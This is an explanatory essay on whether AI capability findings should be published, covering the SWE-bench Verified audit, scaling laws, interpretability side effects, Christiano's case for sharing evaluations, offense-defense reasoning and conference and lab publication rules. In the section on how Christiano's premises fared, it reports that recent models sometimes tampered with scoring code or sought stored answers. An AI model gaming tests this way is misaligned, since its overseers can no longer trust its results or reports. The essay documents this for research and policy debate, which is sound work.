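SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The model edits the code, and automatic tests check whether the edit works. OpenAI helped prepare this version in 2024 as a more reliable measure of coding ability, and developers soon began quoting scores on it when they released models.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit concluding that the benchmark SWE-bench Verified was no longer a useful measure. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, September 2026) and *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* (The Decoder) report the main findings. Frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

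The audit is good evidence that a benchmark can end up in the training data. It is weaker evidence that this makes models more capable, since memorising the answers may raise only the score. The faulty tests make the score even less informative, because a developer who works on the remaining failures is partly teaching the model to pass broken tests.

A benchmark probably improves capabilities more through the choices developers make while trying to raise their scores. They compare two training methods, keep the one that scores higher, and repeat this many times. Some of the methods they keep will also help with other programming problems. It is hard to say how much this benchmark contributed to progress in coding, because companies had strong commercial reasons to improve coding anyway and would have found another way to measure it.

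The effect should be largest where developers already want an ability but have no good way to measure it. Any laboratory that hopes to automate its own work would be tempted to train its models to score well on a public benchmark for automated AI research. Hardly any legitimate company would want to do this with a benchmark for defrauding pensioners, although a criminal group could use such a benchmark to choose between models.

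### Elicitation methods that spread

To find out the most a model can do, testers have to use elicitation. They might let the model write notes to itself, give it a web browser, or tell it to plan before acting. If their report describes these techniques, readers learn how to get the score as well as what it was.

The best-known elicitation method is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a prompt made existing models much better at arithmetic and logic puzzles. They presented this as a discovery about what the models could already do. Users adopted the method at once because it took no effort, and developers later enhanced the models themselves by training them to reason this way without the prompt.

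A more disputed case concerns ARC Evals, a testing organisation that has since become METR. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, ARC Evals tested whether the model could act on its own over many steps, and OpenAI described the tests in the system card that accompanied the model. Soon afterwards a programmer released AutoGPT, a popular program that ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it could pursue a goal with little supervision. Another commenter under *Request* suggests that the system card may have inspired AutoGPT, but doubts that it made more than a few weeks' difference, because many people were already building similar software. This is one person's guess, so it only illustrates how the route could work.

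*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, written at the ARC Evals team's request, favours sharing more but acknowledges that releasing such results is "certainly not straightforward". One practical difficulty is that an AI agent's score means little unless readers know which tools and instructions the agent had, and those details are what they would need to build a similar agent.

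### Results that attract money

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models of different sizes and recorded how well each predicted text. They found that the loss L, the average cost of predicting the next token, fell smoothly as the amount of computation C increased:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. That is only an 11 per cent improvement for a tenfold increase in spending, but the same curve held over many orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate before paying for a huge model how well it would predict text. Later that year OpenAI released GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2.

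A measurement of this kind, called a scaling law, can show developers how to spend their money better, even though it only describes models and doesn't explain them or propose a better design. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the measurement and concluded that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. The team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on more text than usual, and it outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-weight Gopher, which had used about the same amount of computation.

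It is harder to establish how much investment the scaling laws attracted, because investors also saw working products, and ChatGPT probably persuaded more of them than the laws did. But the laws gave companies a reason to expect that a larger investment would produce a better model, which no theory of neural networks could offer at the time.

### How often does this happen?

Some researchers believe that interpretability, at least, has hardly ever improved capabilities. In a 2022 post that reviewed the area under the name "transparency", Hendrycks and a co-author wrote that its insights had not helped researchers understand how to improve models, and that it "currently is not having any impact on capabilities research". In 2023, a commenter under *Request* called the externalities "pretty much zero" and challenged others to name one substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency research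 had decisively influenced. Someone suggested Hyena, but said only that the design might allow much longer prompts if it worked as promised.

The commenter also proposed settling such disputes by experiment. Researchers would apply a safety method to a model and see whether its scores rose on safety or on general ability. This test works for methods that change a model. It would have missed the induction heads case, because Anthropic's paper did not raise any model's scores, and the improvement came months later from different people working on a different architecture.

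Potts takes nearly the opposite view to Hendrycks. Besides the examples from vision and state space models, he points to the study of attention. Language models often direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text even when it carries no useful meaning, which researchers call an *attention sink*. In 2023 Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found that a model breaks down in a long conversation if it discards the first tokens to save memory, but keeps working if it retains them. This observation later influenced the design of widely used models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, give each attention head a learned number that allows it to attend to nothing at all, and the model card compares this to attention sinks.

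Potts's other example is positional encoding, the way a Transformer keeps track of word order. Early models labelled each position in the text separately, which worked poorly on texts longer than those in the training data. Researchers studied why this failed and developed schemes that worked better on long texts, which helped make today's very long prompts possible. Potts notes that enlarging the old scheme would not have been enough.

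Much of the disagreement comes from which research each side counts. Hendrycks and his co-author exclude scaling laws from "transparency", but acknowledge that research on understanding models in a broader sense may have capabilities externalities. Potts includes almost any careful analysis of how networks learn and behave, even if it is informal and intuitive. Under the narrow definition, the main case is H3 and its successors, where the effect was probably modest, while under the broad one, descriptive research has contributed to many of the most important advances of the past decade. A researcher deciding about a particular paper should probably use the broad definition, because developers can use a helpful result whatever field it came from.

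Both sides also have reasons to judge the record as they do. Hendrycks was recommending research areas where safety researchers could avoid speeding up AI. Potts was defending his field against colleagues who dismiss it as useless, so he had good reason to present its contributions generously.

Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who replied to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, takes a position between them. He accepts that authors have credited interpretability with several advances, but says that as far as he knows, none of these contributed to state-of-the-art models. He argues that most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop mattering once developers train larger ones. Attention sinks and the hybrid models suggest that this has become less true since he wrote. He also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the record. So few advances of any kind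 survive that each case is weak evidence, and a single one that did survive could have a very large effect.

### Harmless, or only weak?

Interpretability may have done little for capabilities because it has achieved little so far. Researchers can identify some of the information in a model's activations and explain a few of its mechanisms, but they are far from explaining a whole model. Someone who understood a language model well enough to write one by hand could surely write a better one too. If so, the field's harmless record is a poor guide to the effects of success, and the tools most useful for detecting a deceptive model may be the ones that help developers most.

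The opposing argument is that developers may not need to understand models to improve them. They have improved models enormously with more data, more computation and much trial and error, so even an excellent explanation might save them only a little time. If cases like the attention sink have been rare because the tools are weak, they should become more common as the tools get better, but they should stay rare if developers don't need the tools.

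The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 is too thin to decide between them, and some evidence may be unpublished. In *Labs' unpublishable alignment science*, Tan (2026) guesses that AI companies have an "internal warehouse" of findings that they can't publish because the findings are too closely related to commercial secrets about post-training. If he is right, interpretability may already be improving commercial models without anyone outside the companies knowing, and a lack of published cases would be weak evidence that this is rare.

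The risk also depends on the kind of finding. One more probe is unlikely to change how anyone builds models. But an explanation of *superposition*, the way models represent more concepts in their activations than they have neurons, might let developers build models that do the same work with far less computation.

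## Is it safer to publish what models can do, or to hold it back?

Published descriptions of models can help people build better ones or misuse existing ones, which is a reason to publish less. But holding results back is also risky, because a government can't prepare for an ability it doesn't know about, and a company that underestimates its model may not guard it well against theft.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His definition clearly covers findings, but it is unclear whether Kaffee and colleagues' definition of dual use does.

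Bostrom also distinguished several kinds of hazard, listed in the forum post *Types of information hazards*. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to information that people could already find. If the concern is fraud, a set of solved stories about deceived pensioners would be a data hazard. The advice to have a model list what the victim has and hasn't seen would be an idea hazard, and a headline about how well a public model does this would be an attention hazard. A researcher who withholds the stories but announces that they are too dangerous to release removes the data hazard but may create an attention hazard.

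Calling a result an information hazard means that publishing it carries a risk, though one that may still be worth taking. Paul Christiano makes the most detailed argument that the risk is usually worth taking, at least for test results.

### Christiano's case for sharing

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where ARC Evals began, and wrote the 2023 post that urged the team to share more. He worried mainly about AI systems taking control from people and hardly discussed fraud. His argument covers test tasks, scores and descriptions of what models do well and badly, especially when they work as agents, using tools to take many steps towards a goal. It also covers small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from the results, but not better ways to train the underlying models.

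Christiano starts from the premise that people underestimate what models can do, and that this is dangerous. Developers decide how much to spend on security partly by asking how much harm a stolen model could do. Even cautious developers can make mistakes if they wrongly believe, for example, that their model can't tell a test from real use. Governments mostly react to dangerous abilities they know about. He thought a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk from AI by "tens of percent".

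He then argues that outsiders learn more from such information than developers do. People who work with language models every day already know their abilities well, while an official or an academic in another field may rely entirely on published tests. The people advancing AI fastest are also working hard already, so a little more enthusiasm changes little. A reader of the post added that secrecy can leave safety researchers behind on new developments. Programs like AutoGPT surprised many of them, while people who build such software were discussing it openly.

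Christiano also did not think that any one publication had much effect on the pace of invention. Users discovered chain-of-thought prompting independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI had discussed it internally before training the model. If several people are about to find a technique, publishing it makes it available only slightly sooner.

His last premise is that some of the time lost to faster progress now is regained later. If companies spend billions on larger models and very little on agents, easy improvements to agents will accumulate, and companies will make them all at once when they start investing in agents. He compared these unused improvements to dry tinder. If developers make some of them now, fewer will remain, and progress will be slower later, when models are more powerful and people have more reason to prepare.

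### What a lost day costs

Christiano guessed that if better agents speed up AI by one day now, they return about half a day later. He also guessed that a later day is worth about twice as much as a day now, because researchers will be able to study dangerous systems directly and governments will pay more attention. If *r* is the number of days returned and *v* is the value of a later day, measured in present days, the net effect is

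net effect = v × r − 1

With his figures this is 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the gain and the loss cancel. But he was sympathetic to any value of *r* from 0 to 0.9, and the table shows the result in present days across that range. His *v* of 2 was a rough guess, and he thought it could often be much higher, so the table also includes 4. It includes 1 for someone who values all days equally.

| Days returned later (r) | v = 1 | v = 2 | v = 4 |
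|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

With *v* at 2, his own range gives results from losing a full day to gaining most of one. Anyone who values all days equally gets a loss in every row. The arithmetic can't show that acceleration is harmless, because the answer depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. Christiano was unsure whether the net effect was good or bad. He tentatively guessed that better agents were good on balance, and thought that more investment in AI generally was harmful, but much less so than people feared.

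His case for sharing doesn't require acceleration to be harmless, however. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times the harms of acceleration, even leaving aside the special case of agents. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10 per cent and better understanding cuts it by a fifth, to 8 per cent. By his ratio, acceleration would then add back between 0.2 and 0.4 of a percentage point. If understanding cut the risk by only 0.2 points, the same acceleration would cancel the benefit or outweigh it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that people act on what they learn.

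### How the premises have fared

Christiano liked agents partly because he expected them to be unusually safe for powerful AI. A program like AutoGPT broke a task into steps that a person could read, and at each step the model did roughly what a person would approve of. Nobody had to give it a measurable goal that it could reach by cheating. He thought agents could become about as useful as people before there was any serious *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.

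Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in a reply. He expected developers to train agents end to end, which means letting them attempt a whole task, scoring the result and adjusting the model to score higher. He thought this would improve performance a lot but would be among the worst ways to build agents that people could check. Christiano guessed that it would make only a marginal difference.

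Habryka's forecast was more accurate. Developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to train models to reason at length and complete long tasks. A model rewarded when its programs pass tests can learn to write better programs or to alter the tests. In 2025 METR, formerly ARC Evals, reported that recent models from several companies sometimes tampered with scoring code or looked for the stored answers. Christiano's claim that agents are unusually safe has not held up, at least for agents trained this way.

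He correctly predicted some related developments. Models have gained more and more from chains of reasoning and tools, and those trained end to end still reason in steps that people can read, at least on the surface. Developers still read these chains of thought to check for misbehaviour, but OpenAI's chief scientist now expects the methods for auditing models to get worse and wants a successor to this kind of monitoring.

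The argument about dry tinder has weakened for a different reason. Christiano noted that if everything sped up by a day, everything would arrive a day sooner, so the average value of *r* across all kinds of progress must be zero. *r* is higher in neglected areas and lower in well-funded ones. Agents were neglected in 2023, but today they are a main product of the largest AI companies. Christiano expected *r* to stay above zero for all software progress, so some of the time may still come back, but half a day now looks like too high an estimate. With *v* at 2, the trade is a loss if less than half a day comes back.

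He also claimed that progress came mainly from larger and more efficient models, so developers gained little from knowing in detail what models could and couldn't do. That claim fits the next few years poorly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that OpenAI made GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 with less computation by concentrating on post-training. Post-training often targets particular abilities, so a precise report of a weakness is more useful to a developer that relies on post-training. But a large developer can also find weaknesses in its own models, which limits how much an outside report adds.

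The premises about understanding depend least on how agents are built. An official who doesn't know what a model can do is just as unprepared whether or not the model was trained by reinforcement learning. One reader of the 2023 post pointed out that someone could reject everything Christiano said about agents and still agree with him about sharing test results. His ratio of 5 to 10 remains a guess, and it should be lower now that two of the reasons for thinking acceleration does little harm have weakened, but it could fall a long way and still be above 1.

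A rare result might matter more than all the others together, a danger that a ratio hides. A reader asked what would happen if an analysis of a model's weaknesses unexpectedly led to a large improvement, and suggested preparing for a time when sharing would have to stop. ARC Evals had been more cautious than Christiano wished. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 and Claude left out transcripts and the details of its agents, and gave only the number of agents that completed each task, which made it harder for companies to compete over the scores.

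### Attackers and defenders

Christiano's argument concerns the pace of AI as a whole. For specific misuse, the standard framework comes from Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), who ask in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether a publication helps people who want to do harm more than it helps people who want to prevent it.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after OpenAI delayed the release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics of the delay borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them. The reasoning is that attackers would find the flaws anyway, and defenders can't fix what they don't know about. Shevlane and Dafoe accept this for software but deny that it holds for every field.

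Their framework begins with whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. If not, the next question is whether they could use it. Some attackers never read research papers, and some papers leave out so much that a reader would still need money, skill and months of work. Defensive knowledge can also help attackers, since the design of a fraud detector shows a fraudster what to avoid.

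The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use the result but not to have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this a "Goldilocks zone", and it differs for each part of a publication. A new insight helps strong research groups that narrowly missed it, code helps people who couldn't have written it, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model. A team that publishes its insight without its code hides little from an intelligence agency, but it may keep the method from a small gang.

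Defenders may also already know about a method of attack, in which case publishing it helps them little. Large technology companies, for example, employ many AI researchers and may well discover a method before attackers do. When defenders don't know, the benefit of publishing depends on whether anyone will work on a fix, whether a good fix exists and how easily it can spread.

The table applies these considerations to a flaw in a web browser and to a dataset for training models to keep fraud victims deceived. This framework should help with cases like the second.

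| Consideration | Flaw in a web browser | Training set for fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find | A skilled group might, but most fraudsters wouldn't |
| Can they use it? | Easily, if the report includes working attack code | Yes, if they can fine-tune a model with public weights |
| Does publication help to find a fix? | Yes, because it shows programmers what to repair, often within weeks | A little, because it could help to train detectors and warn banks |
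| Can the fix spread? | Quickly, through automatic updates | Slowly, because banks, platforms and customers each have to change |

Shevlane and Dafoe make the same comparison across several fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key and a lock it opens. Owners could remove the weakness only by giving up master keys, one building at a time. Research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have been worse to publish, because instructions for a centrifuge don't help anyone build better bunkers against a nuclear attack.

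For AI, they tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases". They count only deliberate misuse and leave out benefits such as economic growth, better science and outside scrutiny of laboratories. A paper could therefore be harmful on their measure and still be worth publishing.

### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers often justify publishing by saying that others will soon make the same discovery. Christiano counts this as a reason for sharing. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that attackers may discover something for themselves, but they don't want researchers to consider that another group will soon publish it. They think researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

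Suppose ten groups have each found the same way to make a model better at exploiting false beliefs. Each can truthfully say that its paper would make almost no difference, because nine others could publish the same thing. If all ten reason this way, the method becomes public, even though together they could have kept it private. The groups can avoid this outcome by considering the effect of the whole field's decisions rather than only their own.

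But the reasoning works only if the other groups would follow the same rule. If one of the ten has already decided to publish next month, silence from the other nine delays the method's release by at most a month, and they lose the chance to publish a warning alongside it. A journal or large laboratory, whose decisions others may copy, should consider what would happen if the whole field followed the same rule. A student with no influence over the other groups should give more weight to what will actually happen.

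### Why software gets patches and people don't

Fixing a flaw in a browser usually removes it completely, without taking away anything users want. The company sends the new version to millions of computers, which install it without their owners having to understand the problem.

The weaknesses that AI exploits are often part of ordinary social life. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a 2019 case in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone to get money. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice. To patch that weakness, everyone would have to stop trusting familiar voices, which would also make honest calls harder.

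The same applies to text. Only warning the public about machine-written articles, as some researchers proposed, could make readers suspicious of everything. They would then also reject much that is true, and they would have to keep up the effort every day. A fraud victim's trust in a friendly caller, or a pupil's trust in a tutor, is also useful most of the time. Shevlane and Dafoe studied imitation, but their reasoning should also apply to persuasion, which likewise works through habits that people need.

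Automatic detection solves only part of the problem. In 2019, researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that others could learn to spot it. When they filtered its articles through a detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many new examples. Detecting fake voices would also mean listening to people's calls, even with a perfect detector, and any imperfect detector would sometimes mistake real callers for fakes.

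Institutions are easier to change than people. A bank can delay large transfers to new accounts, and a company can require a second employee to approve a payment. These measures work even if the caller is persuasive, and a warning from researchers might prompt a bank to introduce them. But they protect against particular frauds, not persuasion in general. The defensive case for publishing research on social manipulation is therefore strongest when the research identifies a specific procedure that someone can change.

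### Publishing research on model internals

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability, a safety method, can become dangerous by working well. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long worried about powerful AI, supports the field, but in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) he encouraged researchers to keep their work closed whenever it could significantly advance the capabilities of the best models. He suggested that researchers from different organisations form a network, share freely within it, and promise not to use what they learned to advance capabilities.

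Soares didn't think the field had reached that point. He also thought the field needed to grow, which secrecy would hinder, and that open research aimed directly at better models was a more urgent problem. His concern was that if interpretability gets good enough to make AI safe, it will probably have produced serious capability improvements before then.

A reader of Soares's post went further, arguing that any effective alignment research, meaning research that makes AI systems do what people intend, is powerful capability research "almost by definition". Someone who can steer a powerful system can get more out of it. On this view, researchers can't publish safety work without also advancing capabilities. The claim is plausible for methods of control, such as training on human feedback, but less so for methods that only detect a problem. A probe that shows when a model is lying, for example,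 can warn users without making the model more capable.

In April 2023, two researchers asked colleagues whether to publish work on interpretability. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in response that many attempts to make networks more interpretable make them perform worse. He argued that methods that reduce performance are especially worth publishing, since they help safety and are of little use to anyone who only wants a stronger model. He thought that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it.

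Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replied to the same question, agreed that which project researchers choose matters more than whether they publish it. He wanted a large, open field that valued understanding over higher scores, and he opposed secrecy and paralysis. He thought researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone improve models without adding to the understanding of how they work, but shouldn't try to trace every indirect effect. He also thought newcomers worried far too much.

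The strongest practical objection to Soares's network came from another of his readers, who saw interpretability more as a set of tools than as a search for one great insight. Tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain and fix small faults, as happened with cars and the software libraries that AI researchers use. This reader would accept models being six months more advanced in five years' time if everyone could then look inside them fairly easily.

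How much secrecy hinders research depends on whether progress requires a single theory or well-tested tools. A small group could make progress on a theory of how models store concepts without publishing it, but it couldn't produce a well-tested tool that way. And if only cautious researchers withhold their findings, people who don't share their concerns will build the most capable systems without the safety tools.

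Nanda and Soares reach different conclusions, but both expected interpretability to affect capabilities more as it improves, and neither thought that the ordinary work of 2023 needed to be secret. They disagree about whether researchers could recognise a dangerous result in time. The induction heads paper is a reason to doubt that they could, because its usefulness to designers became clear only after publication. One participant in the 2023 discussion admired the series of Anthropic papers to which it belongs, but thought it had been "pretty harmful to publish". That judgement looks too strong, because the effect on later architectures was probably modest. Sharing the paper in a private network first would at least have given readers a chance to notice its usefulness to designers before it was published.

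### OpenAI publishes its pretraining figures

A company can also reveal information that it would normally keep secret for commercial reasons. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki released the company's measurements of how well its models predict text after pretraining, and proposed that developers use such figures to agree on common limits.

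The measure is log-perplexity, the same average loss per token as in the scaling laws. OpenAI measured it on part of its internal code that the models had not trained on. The last column converts the figures to ordinary perplexity, on the usual assumption that the logarithms are natural.

| Model | Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation | 2.7 |
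| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning | 2.5 |
| A later, unnamed model | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | 2.1 |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | Further abilities that he can't predict | 2.0 |

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which figure. He also fears that AI could produce a rush of new pretraining methods as early as 2027, faster than researchers can learn to monitor the results. Developers should therefore agree not to pass a certain point, defined by perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

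Objections began the same day, when David Manheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log loss of 100. If one company counts 100 tokens and the other counts 130, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 0.77. On OpenAI's scale, that difference is almost as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the model that did new mathematics. Companies could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that an adjustment wouldn't be hard.

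In reply to Manheim, Zach Stein-Perlman raised problems that are harder to fix. A developer could deliberately make a model's perplexity worse while barely affecting the abilities it cares about. A limit on pretraining would also do nothing about post-training. Pachocki himself acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) observes that OpenAI's perplexity figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though the models were released almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone would barely have captured that progress. The figures started falling quickly again in 2026, though Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies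 AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

The proposal also omits what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it and who would check it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

OpenAI's release of internal pretraining metrics is a difficult case for Christiano's premise that developers learn less from disclosure than outsiders do. Developers may know the published models well, but not each other's internal measurements. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes such figures as closely guarded trade secrets, and Pachocki admits that releasing them gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. A rival that learns what happened at 0.76 also has a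 new reason to spend money on reaching that figure.

But the figures don't show how to achieve them, so in Shevlane and Dafoe's terms they are far from sufficient for anyone who wants to build such a model. Outsiders can learn from them that pretraining itself sped up in 2026, which no public test could show. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers perplexity a natural measure to track and to limit, and she hopes other companies will publish theirs.

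OpenAI could have revealed less to competitors by giving the numbers only to an independent evaluator. That might be enough to check whether one company is keeping a promise, but it would be a poor way to start negotiating a common limit, because the other companies would have to agree to a limit without knowing OpenAI's numbers.

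## What publication rules and habits exist, and do they work?

OpenAI decided for itself how much to reveal about its pretraining, and most researchers have nearly as much freedom. Conferences ask authors to consider how their work could be misused but rarely reject a paper over that risk. Companies and evaluators withhold much more, partly for safety and partly for commercial reasons.

### What the main conferences require

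AI researchers publish mainly at conferences rather than in journals. The largest general ones are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the leading conferences on language technology, most of which now use a shared reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review. The table gives their current rules.

| Organiser | What authors provide | What can happen if a reviewer sees a problem |
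|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | A compulsory checklist, but no compulsory section on broader impacts | Ethics reviewers advise, and the program chairs can reject the paper in extreme cases |
| ICML | A compulsory impact statement, which may be a stock text | The same as at NeurIPS |
| ICLR | An optional ethics statement of up to a page | Reviewers report possible violations of the code of ethics, and ICLR can reject the paper at any point |
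| ACL Rolling Review | A compulsory checklist with a question about risks | Ethics reviewers suggest changes, and the conference can accept the paper on conditions or reject it |

All four mention misuse in some form, but none distinguishes between describing a capability and enhancing it, so researchers answer the same questions for both kinds of study.

The NeurIPS code of ethics has the most specific rules on deception. Authors should say whether their approach could help anyone commit theft, fraud or harassment, or impersonate public figures. NeurIPS also refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons deadlier. This is the closest any of the four comes to a ban on enhancement, but the rule depends on the researchers' stated goal.

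Enforcement is mild. NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process". The conference has rarely rejected papers for gross violations, and when it has, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to resubmit.

At ICML, authors can meet the requirement for an impact statement by copying two sentences from the call for papers, to the effect that the work aims to advance machine learning and has many possible consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML's *Research Ethics* adds that authors needn't deal comprehensively with speculative uses of general-purpose methods. Probing and steering are general-purpose methods, so most interpretability papers could probably use the stock text. NeurIPS has been a little stricter about such work. In 2022 it told researchers doing foundational work to point out any direct path they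 saw to a harmful use.

ICML also makes authors responsible for complying with the European Union's AI Act where it applies. The Act bans systems that deceive people, or exploit their age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. But it exempts systems built solely for scientific research, so it would restrict a company selling a fraud assistant more than a university studying one.

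ICLR lists "potentially harmful insights" among the topics that authors might cover in the optional statement. This wording is useful because it covers findings as well as code, data and models. It would include a prompt that makes a model better at exploiting false beliefs. The code of ethics behind the statement is less current. ICLR says it was last reviewed in August 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. Under the code, researchers should also tell the appropriate parties what a system can and can't do, which is a reason to publish descriptive work, or at least to share it with the people who need it.

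Authors who submit through ACL Rolling Review say whether they discussed the risks of their work, including dual use, and can answer no if they explain why. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* tells reviewers to treat an ethical issue as substantial only if the risk of harm exceeds the field's current norms. If language researchers routinely release steering code, one more release would be unlikely to count as substantial, even if the whole practice were unwise.

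The ACL Ethics Committee advises organisers that ethics chairs should review how researchers did the work, not future uses "beyond what authors discuss". Authors who don't mention misuse therefore give the chairs less to examine. But in the same advice, the committee tells organisers to check that papers discuss potential misuse adequately, so a determined reviewer could still object. In its *Ethical review recommendations*, the committee also encourages ordinary reviewers and area chairs, who oversee groups of papers, to reject work on ethical grounds themselves.

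### Objections that come too late

Biology has committees that review a project before it gets federal money, but AI conference reviewers see a study only after the experiments are over. The result may already be public by then, because NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all let authors post a preprint before or during review. Rejecting a paper therefore doesn't keep its method private.

Submitting a paper to ICLR commits its author to publishing it, because ICLR eventually makes every submission public, including those it rejects. For the 2027 conference, submissions were due by 16 September 2026 and reviews came out on 29 October. An author who learned from a review that her steering code was dangerous could still withdraw the paper, but ICLR would keep it online in a section for withdrawn papers and immediately add her name to it.

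For accepted papers only, ICML publishes the original submission and its supplementary files alongside the final version. It introduced this rule in 2026 to improve accountability, and the rule helps readers see what changed during review. But it doesn't suit papers that changed because they contained something dangerous. If an ethics reviewer persuades authors to remove a set of solved fraud stories, the stories will still be public in the original submission unless the program chairs make an exception.

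Authors who want to hold back code also face pressure to share it. ICML considers the availability of code when deciding which papers to accept, and NeurIPS wants enough information for others to reproduce the results. NeurIPS makes some allowance for risky models, which it says authors should release with safeguards, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct. ACL Rolling Review goes further in a sample ethics review of a system that could reveal that people are gay or transgender. The imaginary reviewer sees no way to make the system safe and concludes that the authors can at best promise not to release their model, data and code. Readers would still get a description of the method.

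### Laboratories and evaluators

Companies can stop a paper before anyone outside sees it. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review of how other fields handle dangerous information, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues cite a 2023 post in which Anthropic said it rarely published capabilities research, because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. Although the stated reason is safety, secrecy also protects Anthropic from competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each consideration matters.

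A policy against publishing capabilities research depends on classifying research correctly. It would not have stopped Anthropic's own paper on induction heads unless someone had judged the paper by its possible uses rather than its topic.

Google DeepMind's main reason for restricting publication seems to have shifted from safety to competition. Wasil and colleagues quote its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who in 2023 compared some AI researchers to experimentalists who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. He suggested that the industry might have to stop publishing openly. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that DeepMind had tightened its internal approval process and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The staff said DeepMind was reluctant to help competitors or to publish results that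 made Google's Gemini models look bad. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Delaying a paper about a more efficient architecture by six months might slow AI development slightly, but withholding an unflattering comparison only makes Gemini's weaknesses harder to see.

OpenAI left GPT-4's size, architecture and training data out of its 2023 technical report on the model, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models.

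Evaluators have a further reason for secrecy, since a test stops working once developers can train on it. METR publishes some of its test tasks but keeps many private for this reason. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, said in 2024 that it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. It planned to publish only some of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. In its first published results, that May, it replaced the models' names with colours. The public could learn what leading models could do in general, but a hospital could not have used the results to choose between two of them.

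Evaluators also depend on companies for access. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because METR had received confidential information. An evaluator with confidential information may know more than an evaluator who uses only the public model, but may be less free to report it.

### Choosing a smaller audience

The two researchers who asked colleagues in 2023 whether to publish interpretability work also described four ways to share it, each reaching a larger audience than the last: sending a private draft to a few trusted people, posting on a specialist forum, uploading to a preprint server such as arXiv, and submitting to a conference. An unusually large share of readers on the forums they had in mind, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, care about safety, while most readers at a conference want better models.

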